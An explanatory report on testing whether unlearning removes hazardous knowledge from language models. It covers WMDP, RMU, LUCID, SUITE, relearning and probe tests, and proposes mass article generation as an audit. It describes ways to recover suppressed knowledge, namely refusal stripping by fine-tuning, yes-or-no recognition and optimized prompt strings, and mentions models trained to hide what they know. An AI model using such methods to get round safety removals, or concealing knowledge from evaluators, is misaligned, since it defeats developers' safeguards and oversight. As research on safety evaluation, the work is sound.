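# Mass generation of reference articles as a test of whether unlearning worked

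## Removing knowledge from a language model and checking that it is gone

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The field grew out of privacy law. European rules give people a right to have their data erased, and researchers wanted a way to honour such requests after a company had already trained a model on the data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also try to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems. Checking whether the removal worked is difficult because a model can stop stating a fact while its weights still hold it.

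One way to test whether unlearning worked would be to have the model write thousands of explanatory articles across the field and check them for the knowledge that was supposed to be removed.

### How a model holds knowledge

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Its knowledge is stored in these numbers, not in a separate file of facts. Researchers call whatever a model can state without a search engine or supplied documents its parametric knowledge. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-type models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes.

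It is less clear where a model stores a given fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes research that traced individual facts to particular "knowledge neurons" and edited them there. But *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reviews later work suggesting that models store the same fact in several places. It also reviews evidence that recall depends on wording. For example, a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to infer that B is A. So a developer cannot delete a fact as if it were a database entry, and an edit that stops a model from recalling a fact in one way may leave it able to recall the fact in another.

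### Why remove knowledge at all

Training a model to refuse is easier than removing its knowledge, but refusal can be undone. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Proud and Fram (2026) explain in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker who has the weights can strip out refusal with a little fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or a single edit to the model's internals. This restores the capability because refusal training leaves it in the parameters. If the knowledge were missing, stripping out refusal would leave the attacker with little.

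Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold, whereas removal eliminates the knowledge from the weights, so that getting it back takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. Removal cannot make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can always train a model from scratch. Proud and Fram therefore aim, in practice, to make recovery require a lot of computing power.

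Most methods work from two bodies of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set what it should keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as a sum to minimize:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. The same paper groups twelve methods by their forget loss. Some push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. Others disrupt its internal representations of the forget set. The best known of these, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), steers the representations toward a random vector. A third group trains the model to reply that it does not know, which is hard to distinguish from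 refusal training.

### What would count as gone

A natural standard for unlearning is a reference model, meaning a similar model that never saw the targeted material. The reference model may still answer some questions about that material correctly, by guessing or by reasoning from other things it learned. A successfully unlearned model should therefore score about the same as the reference model.

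Which material the reference model should have missed is a matter of dispute. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues separate two goals that share a name. Untraining undoes the influence of particular examples. Unlearning goes further and takes out the whole concept that the examples represent. If D is the training data, S the forget set and S-full every example of the concept anywhere in D, the two targets are:

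- untraining: match a model trained on D without S
- unlearning: match a model trained on D without S-full

A dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set holds two circles and a star, and the remaining data has plenty of other circles but few other stars. A perfectly untrained model gets the star wrong but still gets the two circles right, because it learned what a circle is from the other circles. A model that has unlearned "being a circle or a star" gets all three wrong.

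Triantafillou and colleagues class dangerous knowledge as an unlearning problem. This makes sense because the concern about weapons is whether the model knows a technique, regardless of which paper it learned it from. The classification rules out some tests, such as membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data. These attacks suit untraining, but a model could pass them for every document in the forget set and still know the subject from other documents.

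Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too broadly for language models. They would reserve it for deleting a precisely specified dataset, which succeeds if the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They would call other interventions suppression, obfuscation, knowledge editing, refusal, or filters around the model. By this standard, WMDP, a fixed set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, measures suppression of a capability.

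They agree that it is often enough for a model not to answer when the only aim is to control outputs, but they warn that the influence of the data may survive and resurface once someone modifies the model. They respond to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model by saying that researchers should then name the best available substitute and explain what it represents. If a retrained model still answers because the same facts appear elsewhere in its data, a correctly unlearned model should also answer under their definition.

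Removing only the influence of particular training data makes sense for a copyright claim but little sense for weapons knowledge, which a developer wants gone whatever its source. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this narrower goal, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Most safety work uses "unlearning" in the broader sense of removing a concept, which is the right target for hazardous knowledge. Both papers agree that the standard should be a model trained without the material in question, though they differ on what that material includes. A low score cannot be interpreted without that comparison, which is harder to make for a whole field of knowledge because nobody can list every passage in a training set that bears on it.

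### Ask, retrain or look inside

The simplest check is a behavioural test, which looks only at what the model outputs, but its results can change with the form of the question. Proud and Fram trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test, including "What is the capital of Canada?" Proud and Fram then took candidate answers proposed by a much smaller model, put them to the models one at a time as yes-or-no questions, and compared the probabilities of "yes". When the right answer was among the candidates, the models picked it 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the untouched model. These were easy facts, and over all 159 questions the method did slightly worse than taking the smaller model's most common guess. It was therefore not useful as an attack, but it shows that a model can refuse every question and still recognise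 the right answers nearly as well as before.

The RMU runs support the same conclusion. The deepest edits reduced the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 0.47 and 0.60, but the yes-or-no comparison still identified the true answer for every fact.

A relearning test retrains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the lost knowledge returns. If the knowledge returns far faster than a reference model could learn it, the weights must still have held it. Proud and Fram obtained five versions of a model that had each lost at least half of its skill in the programming language Perl, while the measured damage to neighbouring skills stayed within preset limits. All five regained at least half of the lost performance from eight training examples. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the concern that the retraining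 itself may supply the answers. Experimenters can reduce this problem by retraining on some facts and testing on unrelated ones.

Finally, a probe reads information from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than from its output. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports one that seems to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. In a model trained to hide what it knew, recognition was 0.85 for the concealed answers and 0.30 for items it did not know. In another model, unlearning with RMU reduced recognition from 0.85 to 0.39, close to that model's baseline of 0.35 for unknown items.

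That result alone suggests removal, but it is hard to reconcile with the yes-or-no results, where knowledge survived RMU, although the models and facts were different. Proud and Fram also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated data restored benchmark scores after RMU. Possibly RMU scrambles the states that a probe reads, so a low reading can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that access to it is broken. A probe may therefore be better at detecting concealed knowledge than at confirming removal.

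### Why articles instead of questions

Another problem with behavioural tests is coverage, the share of the targeted knowledge that they examine. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) audited models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. After the experimenters dropped the questions that the model had got wrong before unlearning, 16 remained for two authors and 80 for ten. Sixteen questions may be enough to cover two fictional lives, but a scientific field contains many thousands of facts, and the examiner has to decide in advance which ones to ask about.

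A fixed set of questions tests only what its author thought to ask. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, call the resulting distortion availability bias, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A model can score very well on those questions, or very badly after unlearning, while large areas of related knowledge go untested. The risk of being misled is even greater if the developer tunes the unlearning method until the score on a known test falls.

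Their alternative is materialization, which means repeatedly prompting a model to write down what it knows, as separate facts or whole articles. Saeed and Razniewski had ordinary models write over a million encyclopedia articles from memory, using the links in each article as subjects for the next. The models had no access to search, so that text from their weights could not be confused with text from web pages. Checkers can then split an article into single claims and compare each with outside evidence.

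To test an unlearned model this way, one would have it generate articles across the whole targeted field and look for knowledge that remains. An article can include material that no examiner had listed. It also requires connected explanation, which is closer to what a person seeking help would want than a multiple-choice answer is.

### What a missing fact means

A correct and specific statement in an article is good evidence that the unlearned model can still produce the knowledge, provided a reference model would not have guessed it. A missing fact is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but withhold it, or unlearning may have damaged it so badly that it writes nonsense. An evaluator has to distinguish between these explanations.

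Unlearning damages models often enough to take seriously. Fan and colleagues show one hazardous-knowledge question on which two unlearned models switched from the right option to the same wrong one. When asked to answer in their own words, one model repeated a meaningless string and the other wrote an irrelevant sentence. Under multiple-choice scoring, both count as successful forgetting. Generated articles would at least reveal the damage, but an evaluator who only counted hazardous facts would still give a broken model a perfect score.

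The harm can also spread well beyond the target. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. Up to 75.2% of them drew answers from the unlearned model that scored 1 out of 10, though the original model could answer them. For questions on more distant topics, the figure reached 98.7%, but the researchers had trained another model to search for questions that made the unlearned one fail, then kept the most successful. The higher figure therefore shows that such gaps exist but gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

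An article may also omit a fact the model knows because the fact did not come up, which can happen even with a model that nobody has tampered with. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the same encyclopedia, Saeed and Razniewski warn that each article is a single attempt under a fixed prompt, and that "an omitted fact is not evidence the model lacks it".

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the gap between what models store and what they can recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning time they could not recall 25–33% of them. Requiring four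 correct answers is strict, and a looser standard would shrink the gap. Still, the models did worst on rare facts, and hazardous details are likely to be rare. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model left out the same fact before unlearning.

### What researchers have tried

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested for remaining hazardous knowledge by having an unlearned model write articles in bulk. The large article-writing projects used ordinary models. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) comes closest. It used machine-written textbook chapters as the training data for unlearning (the forget set), but not to check the result.

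There is also no agreed case of successful unlearning on which to try the idea. Proud and Fram looked for a method that developers could apply after finding a dangerous capability, that withstood attacks on the weights, and that left neighbouring skills intact. None of the methods they tested met all three criteria. They used harmless stand-ins such as geography and Perl, in public models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the result does not settle what a large developer could achieve on real hazards. It does make it safer to assume, until someone shows otherwise, that any unlearned model's knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed.

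The evidence on mass-generated articles has to come from studies that each test part of the idea. Some ask unlearned models a fixed set of questions, questions generated from the forget set, or the same questions many times. Others extract knowledge on a large scale from models that have not undergone unlearning. Relearning tests and probes help check what the outputs seem to show, and models trained without the hazardous text come closest to showing how a model behaves when the knowledge is really absent.

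## WMDP: a fixed set of multiple-choice questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is the most popular test of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with the unlearning method RMU.

The benchmark consists of 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Fan and colleagues list the tests used to evaluate twelve unlearning methods. For the seven methods with WMDP results, the evidence of forgetting on WMDP came only from multiple-choice questions.

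### Why the questions are indirect

Publishing questions about how to build a weapon could help someone build one, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material. They sorted knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, hazardous knowledge that they did not want to publish, and a middle level that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a part of it. All the questions come from the middle level. In cybersecurity, for instance, an attack program has several components, so a model that knows nothing about them should be little help in assembling the program.

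The test works only if knowledge of the middle level goes together with knowledge of the hazards. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is encouraging, but the check covered only one model and one field, and the private questions had the same format as the public ones.

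Indirect questions also have a drawback. Much of the knowledge at the middle level has legitimate uses, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders study the same techniques as attackers. Li and colleagues favoured offensive topics for this reason. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

### What a score near 25% means

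To score a model, a test program shows it a question with its options and reads off how probable the model considers each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next thing to write. The most probable letter counts as the answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) gives the formula for accuracy over N questions:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1{predicted letter = correct letter}

Each term in the sum is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

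This scoring method has the advantage that the model cannot refuse, because the program takes a letter from the probabilities, whatever the model would have written in a conversation. Fan and colleagues found that methods that train a model to reject questions lowered WMDP scores less than other methods did.

*Unlearners Can Lie* goes too far in treating the score as showing whether the model has "truly forgotten" the material. Chance may not be the right target, because a reference model could score above 25% by using general biology to rule out some options. A score of exactly 25% can also mean that the model picks the same letter every time.

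### How RMU works

RMU changes the activations that each layer of a model passes to the next when the model reads text like the forget set. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one layer to work on.
2. Draw a random direction, u, and keep it fixed for the rest of the training.
3. Run forget text through the model being edited, and measure how far its activations at the chosen layer are from a long vector pointing along u.
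4. Run retain text through both models, and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink both distances, then repeat with new text.

In symbols, RMU minimizes

L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here t is a token (a word or part of a word), h(t) is the edited model's activation for it, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's. E is the average over the forget or retain text. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α balances forgetting against retention, as λ does in the general objective.

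The retain term keeps the model from changing much on ordinary text. The forget term makes the activations on hazardous text very large, and experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that later layers then process them poorly. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered the activations toward those of a novice in the subject, until the team discovered that the size of the activations mattered much more than their direction. RMU uses a random direction instead and performs just as well.

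RMU therefore seems to disrupt the model's processing when certain subjects come up, rather than delete particular facts. Li and colleagues changed only three layers and concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

The choice of texts also affects what the score can show. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers that the question writers had drawn on. The training did not include the questions, but because itშared their sources, a low score is weak evidence that RMU removed hazardous biology those papers did not cover. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. The team had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. As a result, nothing in the training marked the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology.

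### The results in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after RMU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many general subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

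This was a large advance over the three older methods that the team tried on Zephyr-7B. None of them brought the model's biology score below 43%, and all three damaged its general knowledge more. Zephyr's chemistry score, which nobody had tried to lower, stayed at 45.8%.

*The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, went further and described unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". The scores do not establish complete removal. Random guessing on 1,273 questions would rarely give a score more than two or three percentage points from 25%, so Zephyr's 31.2% is clearly above chance, by about 79 questions. Those extra correct answers could have come from leftover hazardous knowledge or from sensible guesses.

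The MMLU average also hid large drops in some subjects close to the unlearned material. Zephyr's score in virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and its score in computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Its score in college biology fell by only about five points.

### The limits its makers stated

Li and colleagues described several limitations of WMDP. Four-option questions may not reveal dangers that appear only in longer tasks. A model can also answer from memory without understanding the material, particularly in biology, where many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. The questions don't test whether a model would give an attacker useful help at the right moment, and they stay fixed as threats change. Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone could create "a false sense of model safety", and they suggested that tests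 of open-ended conversation might suit future models better.

They also limited their claims to models that users can reach only through a company's interface. Once the weights are public, anyone can put the knowledge back. In their experiment, further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost accuracy.

*The WMDP Benchmark* argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan. The claim about low scores is plausible for a model that nobody has altered, because only ignorance would make it fail the questions. An unlearned model could also fail them because its developer trained it to fail on this material.

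### How the format changes the result

Fan and colleagues tested unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WMDP questions, both as multiple choice and with written answers, which a second model checked for the correct fact. They compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from its original predictions on the forget set. On multiple choice, the RMU model scored 27% and the NPO model 28%. In written answers, the RMU model gave the correct fact 16% of the time and the NPO model 2%, compared with 70% for the original model.

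So RMU probably left some knowledge that the multiple-choice test didn't detect, but it is hard to say how much. In the paper's example, the original model's written answer begins with an option letter, which suggests that the models could still see the options and may have guessed some of the correct answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 32% by multiple choice and 34% in writing after RMU.

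NPO's 2% doesn't clearly show forgetting either, because NPO damaged the model's ability to write. The NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 0% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the RMU version scored 90%. The difference barely showed up on multiple-choice questions, with the NPO version scoring 72% on MMLU and the RMU version 76%.

Even a single multiple-choice question can be scored in more than one way. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* sets out two:

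- by letter: the letter ℓ with the highest Pr(ℓ | question and options)
- by text: the answer a with the highest (1/|a|) × log Pr(a | question)

Scoring by text leaves the options out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each full answer, averaged over its length |a|. Scores by letter can differ from scores by text and from scores in free writing. When the experimenters added an optimized string to the prompts, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. The string may have helped the model pick letters without restoring the knowledge, so multiple choice can overstate a model's knowledge as well as understate it.

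The wording of the wrong options also affects scores. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget texts. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better, as expected when one option no longer fits the question. The RMU version's accuracy dropped by 28%, to nearly random, although the right answer was still among the options. The model still knew these subjects, but one out-of-place term was enough to disrupt its answers. An RMU model may therefore get a WMDP question wrong because of the question's vocabulary rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

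### WMDP++ and the neighbouring knowledge

Few MMLU questions come close to the subjects that developers want a model to forget, so a good MMLU score can hide a lot of damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) addresses this with an extended benchmark, WMDP++, which adds 100 safe "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, all on topics next to the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 sorted the original questions into 25 categories per field and wrote four safe questions for each category. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only AI judges checked the biology ones.

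Unlearning biology with RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score on the boundary questions from 98% to 47%. The usual measures of harm showed much smaller drops, of about one point on MMLU and three on high-school and college biology.

Diamant and colleagues tested five methods on two models. Before unlearning, the models answered at least 96% of the boundary questions correctly. Afterwards they scored 26% to 67% in biology and 25% to 77% in cybersecurity. The models with the highest boundary scores had also unlearned the least. The one that scored 67% in biology still answered 46% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the one that scored 77% in cybersecurity had dropped only from 44% to 36% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions.

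The boundary questions are probably easier than the "expert-level" label suggests. The original Llama model correctly answered all 100 of the biology ones but only 69% of WMDP's own biology questions. This does not explain why scores fell so far after unlearning. The cause could again be shared vocabulary rather than lost knowledge.

Some of the models may have been choosing answers without regard to the questions. When Diamant and colleagues put solved examples before the biology boundary questions, four of the five unlearned Llama models scored exactly 25% with examples from either of two sets. A model that always chose the same letter would get that score if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

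The WMDP++ tests also indicate that manipulated prompts can restore much of the accuracy lost under many unlearning methods, though RMU is among the more resistant.

### What a low score leaves open

A WMDP score near 25% shows that a model no longer reliably picks the right options on a public set of multiple-choice questions. The score may also reflect tuning to those questions. Diamant and colleagues chose settings for several of their models by looking for the largest drop on WMDP with the smallest loss on MMLU.

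The same model might still explain the subject in prose, including material that none of the 3,668 questions cover. The written answers that Fan and colleagues collected suggest this, although they were replies to questions that someone else had chosen. An RMU model might instead produce nonsense from the first paragraph, because an article on a forgotten subject would be full of the vocabulary that disrupts it. Its WMDP score does not indicate which would happen.

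## LUCID: questions generated from everything the model was told to forget

An examiner can derive at least one question from every fact in the forget set, instead of relying on a fixed set of questions. LUCID, a program that automates this, is the closest published work to a systematic audit of an unlearned model. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried it on models from MUSE, a popular unlearning benchmark.

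MUSE has one part based on news articles and another on the Harry Potter books. It includes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that was trained further on all of these texts and must then forget some of them. According to Ko and colleagues, MUSE scores six things: verbatim repetition, knowledge of the content, privacy leakage, general usefulness, and how well a method handles large requests and successive requests. Its knowledge test has only 100 questions.

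### From text to questions

LUCID works in three steps:

1. A program extracts single facts from the forget and retain texts. Each fact is a triple: two things and the relation between them. The triples from each text form a knowledge graph, in which things are points and facts are the lines joining them.
2. LUCID drops every fact that appears in both graphs.
3. A language model receives each remaining fact, together with the passage it came from, and writes about four questions with reference answers.

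Suppose the forget text is a newspaper article about an invented bakery, and the retain text is a guide to the town.

| Fact from the article | In the guide's graph? | What LUCID does |
|---|---|---|
| (Orrin Bakery, located in, Pell) | Yes | Drops the fact |
| (Orrin Bakery, founded by, Tilda Marsh) | No | Asks who founded the bakery |
| (Orrin Bakery, opened in, 1931) | No | Asks when it opened |
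| (Tilda Marsh, sister of, Jonas Marsh) | No | Asks who Tilda's brother is |

A correctly unlearned model should still know where the bakery is, because the guide gives its location. If G stands for a set of facts, the test covers

G_test = G_forget \ G_retain

which means the facts in the forget graph that are not in the retain graph.

The match has to be exact. If the guide mentions that Tilda Marsh started the bakery, the program might record (Tilda Marsh, founder of, Orrin Bakery). LUCID would miss the match, so it would still include a question about who founded the bakery and count a right answer as a failure to forget.

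The extraction also makes mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues checked 100 passages from each part of MUSE by hand, 76% of the facts extracted from news and 61% of those extracted from books matched the text. The program found only about two facts per passage, so it probably missed many. Triples are also poorly suited to recording procedures or explanations, which may be the most important part of hazardous knowledge.

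### What LUCID found on MUSE

LUCID extracted 24,763 facts from the news forget texts and 41,123 from the books. About a third of each set also appeared in the retain texts. LUCID turned the rest into 69,609 questions about the news and 111,855 about the books.

By comparison, MUSE's own questions covered 0.78% of the news facts and 7.11% of the book facts. These figures are generous, because Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as covered if a question involved the same two things, even if it didn't ask how they were related.

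The table shows how many answers contained every word of the reference answer. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget text badly. The task vector method measures how training on the forget text changes the weights, then subtracts that change. To protect other knowledge, one version of NPO also trains the model on the retain text, and the other keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original ones.

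| Model | News, MUSE | News, LUCID | Books, MUSE | Books, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 4,688 | 25 | 4,729 |
| Gradient ascent | 18 | 3,702 | 6 | 3,490 |
| NPO, training on retain text | 27 | 4,454 | 0 | 1,435 |
| NPO, original predictions | 19 | 3,780 | 4 | 3,447 |
| Task vectors | 33 | 4,853 | 25 | 4,700 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that LUCID found up to a thousand times as many remembered answers as MUSE. Much of that difference arises because LUCID has hundreds of times as many questions. The proportional drops are more informative. On the books, gradient ascent reduced the count by 76% on MUSE's questions but by only 26% on LUCID's. After one version of NPO, MUSE found no remembered answers, while LUCID found 1,435.

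It is harder to tell how much the models really remembered, because the tables include no reference model and Llama 2's earlier training data probably included a lot about Harry Potter, even before it was trained on the books. Even before unlearning, the model gave the exact answer to only about 7% of LUCID's news questions, so most wrong answers afterwards are not evidence of forgetting.

The counts also depend on the marking rule. When a second model judged whether the answers had the right meaning, the count for news before unlearning rose from 4,688 to 23,605, and no method brought it below 21,571. On MUSE's news questions, the same change of rule lowered the count from 33 to 19. I therefore have more trust in the finding that MUSE missed a lot than in any particular total.

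### Facts that belong to both sets

To see how much the shared facts matter, Jiang and colleagues put them back into the news test, which grew from 69,609 questions to 126,224. The number of exact answers after gradient ascent rose from 3,702 to 13,298, so most of these apparent failures to forget were about things the model was supposed to keep.

Including the shared facts raised the average score for matching words by 19.7% to 26.1%, depending on the unlearning method, and the score for matching meaning by 32.4% to 35.2%. A higher score means that the model appears to remember more, so the overlap makes unlearning look less effective than it is. Jiang and colleagues conclude the opposite in one passage, but the first version of the paper, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal*, correctly describes the effect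 as inflated memorization.

MUSE has this problem too. Of the 2,922 book facts its questions covered, 84% also appeared in the retain texts. Articles about a hazardous field would also contain a lot of ordinary science, which an evaluator would have to separate out before counting failures to forget.

### The same facts from another direction

LUCID tests many facts with fairly uniform questions. SUITE, the benchmark in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tests fewer facts in more ways. It covers 25 facts on each of four topics, including the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

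One of the facts is that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. SUITE approaches it through three kinds of question:

- **Direct:** how long after liftoff did Challenger break apart?
- **Reverse:** which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- **Indirect:** how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen?

Each question comes in 15 wordings. One language model wrote the training wordings and another wrote the test wordings, so that a model could not pass by learning one writer's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the roughly 45 test wordings elicits it.

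Peleg and colleagues first used only direct questions, as a narrower benchmark does, to unlearn the Challenger topic from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of facts each model retained as the researchers widened the test. The PDU method treats the balance between forgetting and retention as a constrained optimization problem.

| Model | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | All three kinds |
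|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 |

The RMU result is the most damaging because the model supplied most of the facts it had seemed to forget when the questions didn't name Challenger. Peleg and colleagues found that the capitalized word "Challenger" triggered the disruption even in unrelated questions, while the lowercase word did not. This fits the earlier evidence that RMU responds to vocabulary.

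The NPO and PDU results are less clear, because most of the increase came from reverse questions. A model might answer "Challenger" because that is the shuttle best known for breaking up after liftoff, even if it has not retained the figure of 73 seconds. Three other methods did much better, with at most 16% of the facts retained on the full test.

Part of the failure came from the training data. Adding reverse questions and more varied retain questions to it reduced the share of known facts to 12% for NPO and 36% for PDU, but RMU stayed at 100%.

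Even a low SUITE score does not show that the information was removed. The team's own method, JensUn++, performed best, but it trains the model to reply that it cannot verify the information, so the information could easily be suppressed rather than removed.

SUITE also tests whether the model keeps what it should. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle Challenger that were unrelated to the disaster. After training on direct questions alone, the unlearned models answered between 0% and 16%.

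### Harmless knowledge that disappears

LUCID would miss this kind of damage because its questions cover only what the model should forget. Jiang and colleagues leave questions about the retain graph for future work.

The "knowledge holes" study by Ko and colleagues looked for such damage directly. Its figure of 98.7% irrelevant or nonsensical answers came from an RMU model, on harmless questions that the researchers selected in five steps:

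1. They wrote questions around keywords from the forget and retain texts.
2. They used these as starting points for a second language model, which they rewarded for writing valid questions that the unlearned model answered badly.
3. They kept only the 1,627 questions that earned the maximum reward, which went to valid questions with gibberish answers.
4. An AI filter removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, leaving 359.
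5. They removed near-duplicates, leaving 75.

The unlearned model had already failed every question in the final set, so the 98.7% mainly shows that it failed nearly all of them again. The original model answered the same questions well, averaging 7.7 out of 10, so the failures do reflect damage from unlearning.

The researchers wrote 105 questions around forget-set keywords without searching for failures, and these are a better guide to how much the model lost. The RMU model's answers to 45.7% of them received the lowest possible score. Across the study's four methods, this share ranged from 31.7% to 75.2%.

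The search was meant to reach unrelated subjects, but Ko and colleagues found that for RMU it stayed close to the forgotten subject. One failed question was about how virology relates to other sciences.

Repairing the damage is difficult. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with a different method and retrained it on the harmless questions it had failed. Its answers improved, but harmful answers also returned, at a rate of 10% with one training objective and 90% with another. A new search then found more harmless questions that the model failed.

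### When nobody has a list

LUCID needs a written record of what the model should forget. MUSE has one because its creators chose the texts and trained the model on them. A developer who wants to remove dangerous biology from an ordinary model has no such record, because the model learned it from many documents and may have combined facts from several of them. Running LUCID on the WMDP forget set would cover only the part of the model's knowledge of the field that appears in the set's papers.

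One response is to do without a list and crawl the model for whatever facts it can produce, as the GPTKB project does. Another is to have a language model write the list. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* describes a method that needs only the name of a field, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini divides the field into 10 subfields and, for each subfield, writes 20 points for each of four audiences, from schoolchildren to doctoral students, for a total of 800 points. The model then writes five textbook chapters per point, or 4,000 chapters, and the 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

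This worked well in some cases. With RMU on Mistral-7B, the machine-written and expert-selected sets both lowered the WMDP biology score from 67.5% to 30.9%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, however, the expert-selected set lowered it from 71.0% to 27.8%, and the machine-written set only to 49.2%. For Harry Potter, the generated chapters generally worked better than excerpts from the novels.

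These experiments measured how varied and relevant the text was, but not how much of the field it covered. The intermediate steps made the text less repetitive, which improved unlearning for biology but made little difference for cybersecurity. If both the chapters and the questions missed a subject, the multiple-choice scores would not show the gap.

If a developer reuses the generator to write the test, perhaps by running LUCID on the chapters, the test could share the forget set's gaps. If GPT-4o-mini left out a subject, the developer would neither try to remove it from the model nor ask about it, and the model could pass with that knowledge intact. This is my inference, and none of these studies tested it.

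Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) give some support for this concern in *From Domains to Instances*. They argue that text from an outside generator can fail to match the target model's knowledge, and that ordinary prompting often misses implicit knowledge. They therefore have the target model write its own forget set. The earlier textbook study also tried this. Mistral's own chapters worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama 3's biosecurity chapters worked less well. Self-written text avoids the mismatch between two models, but it can still omit some of the target model's knowledge.

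### Two other meanings of "coverage"

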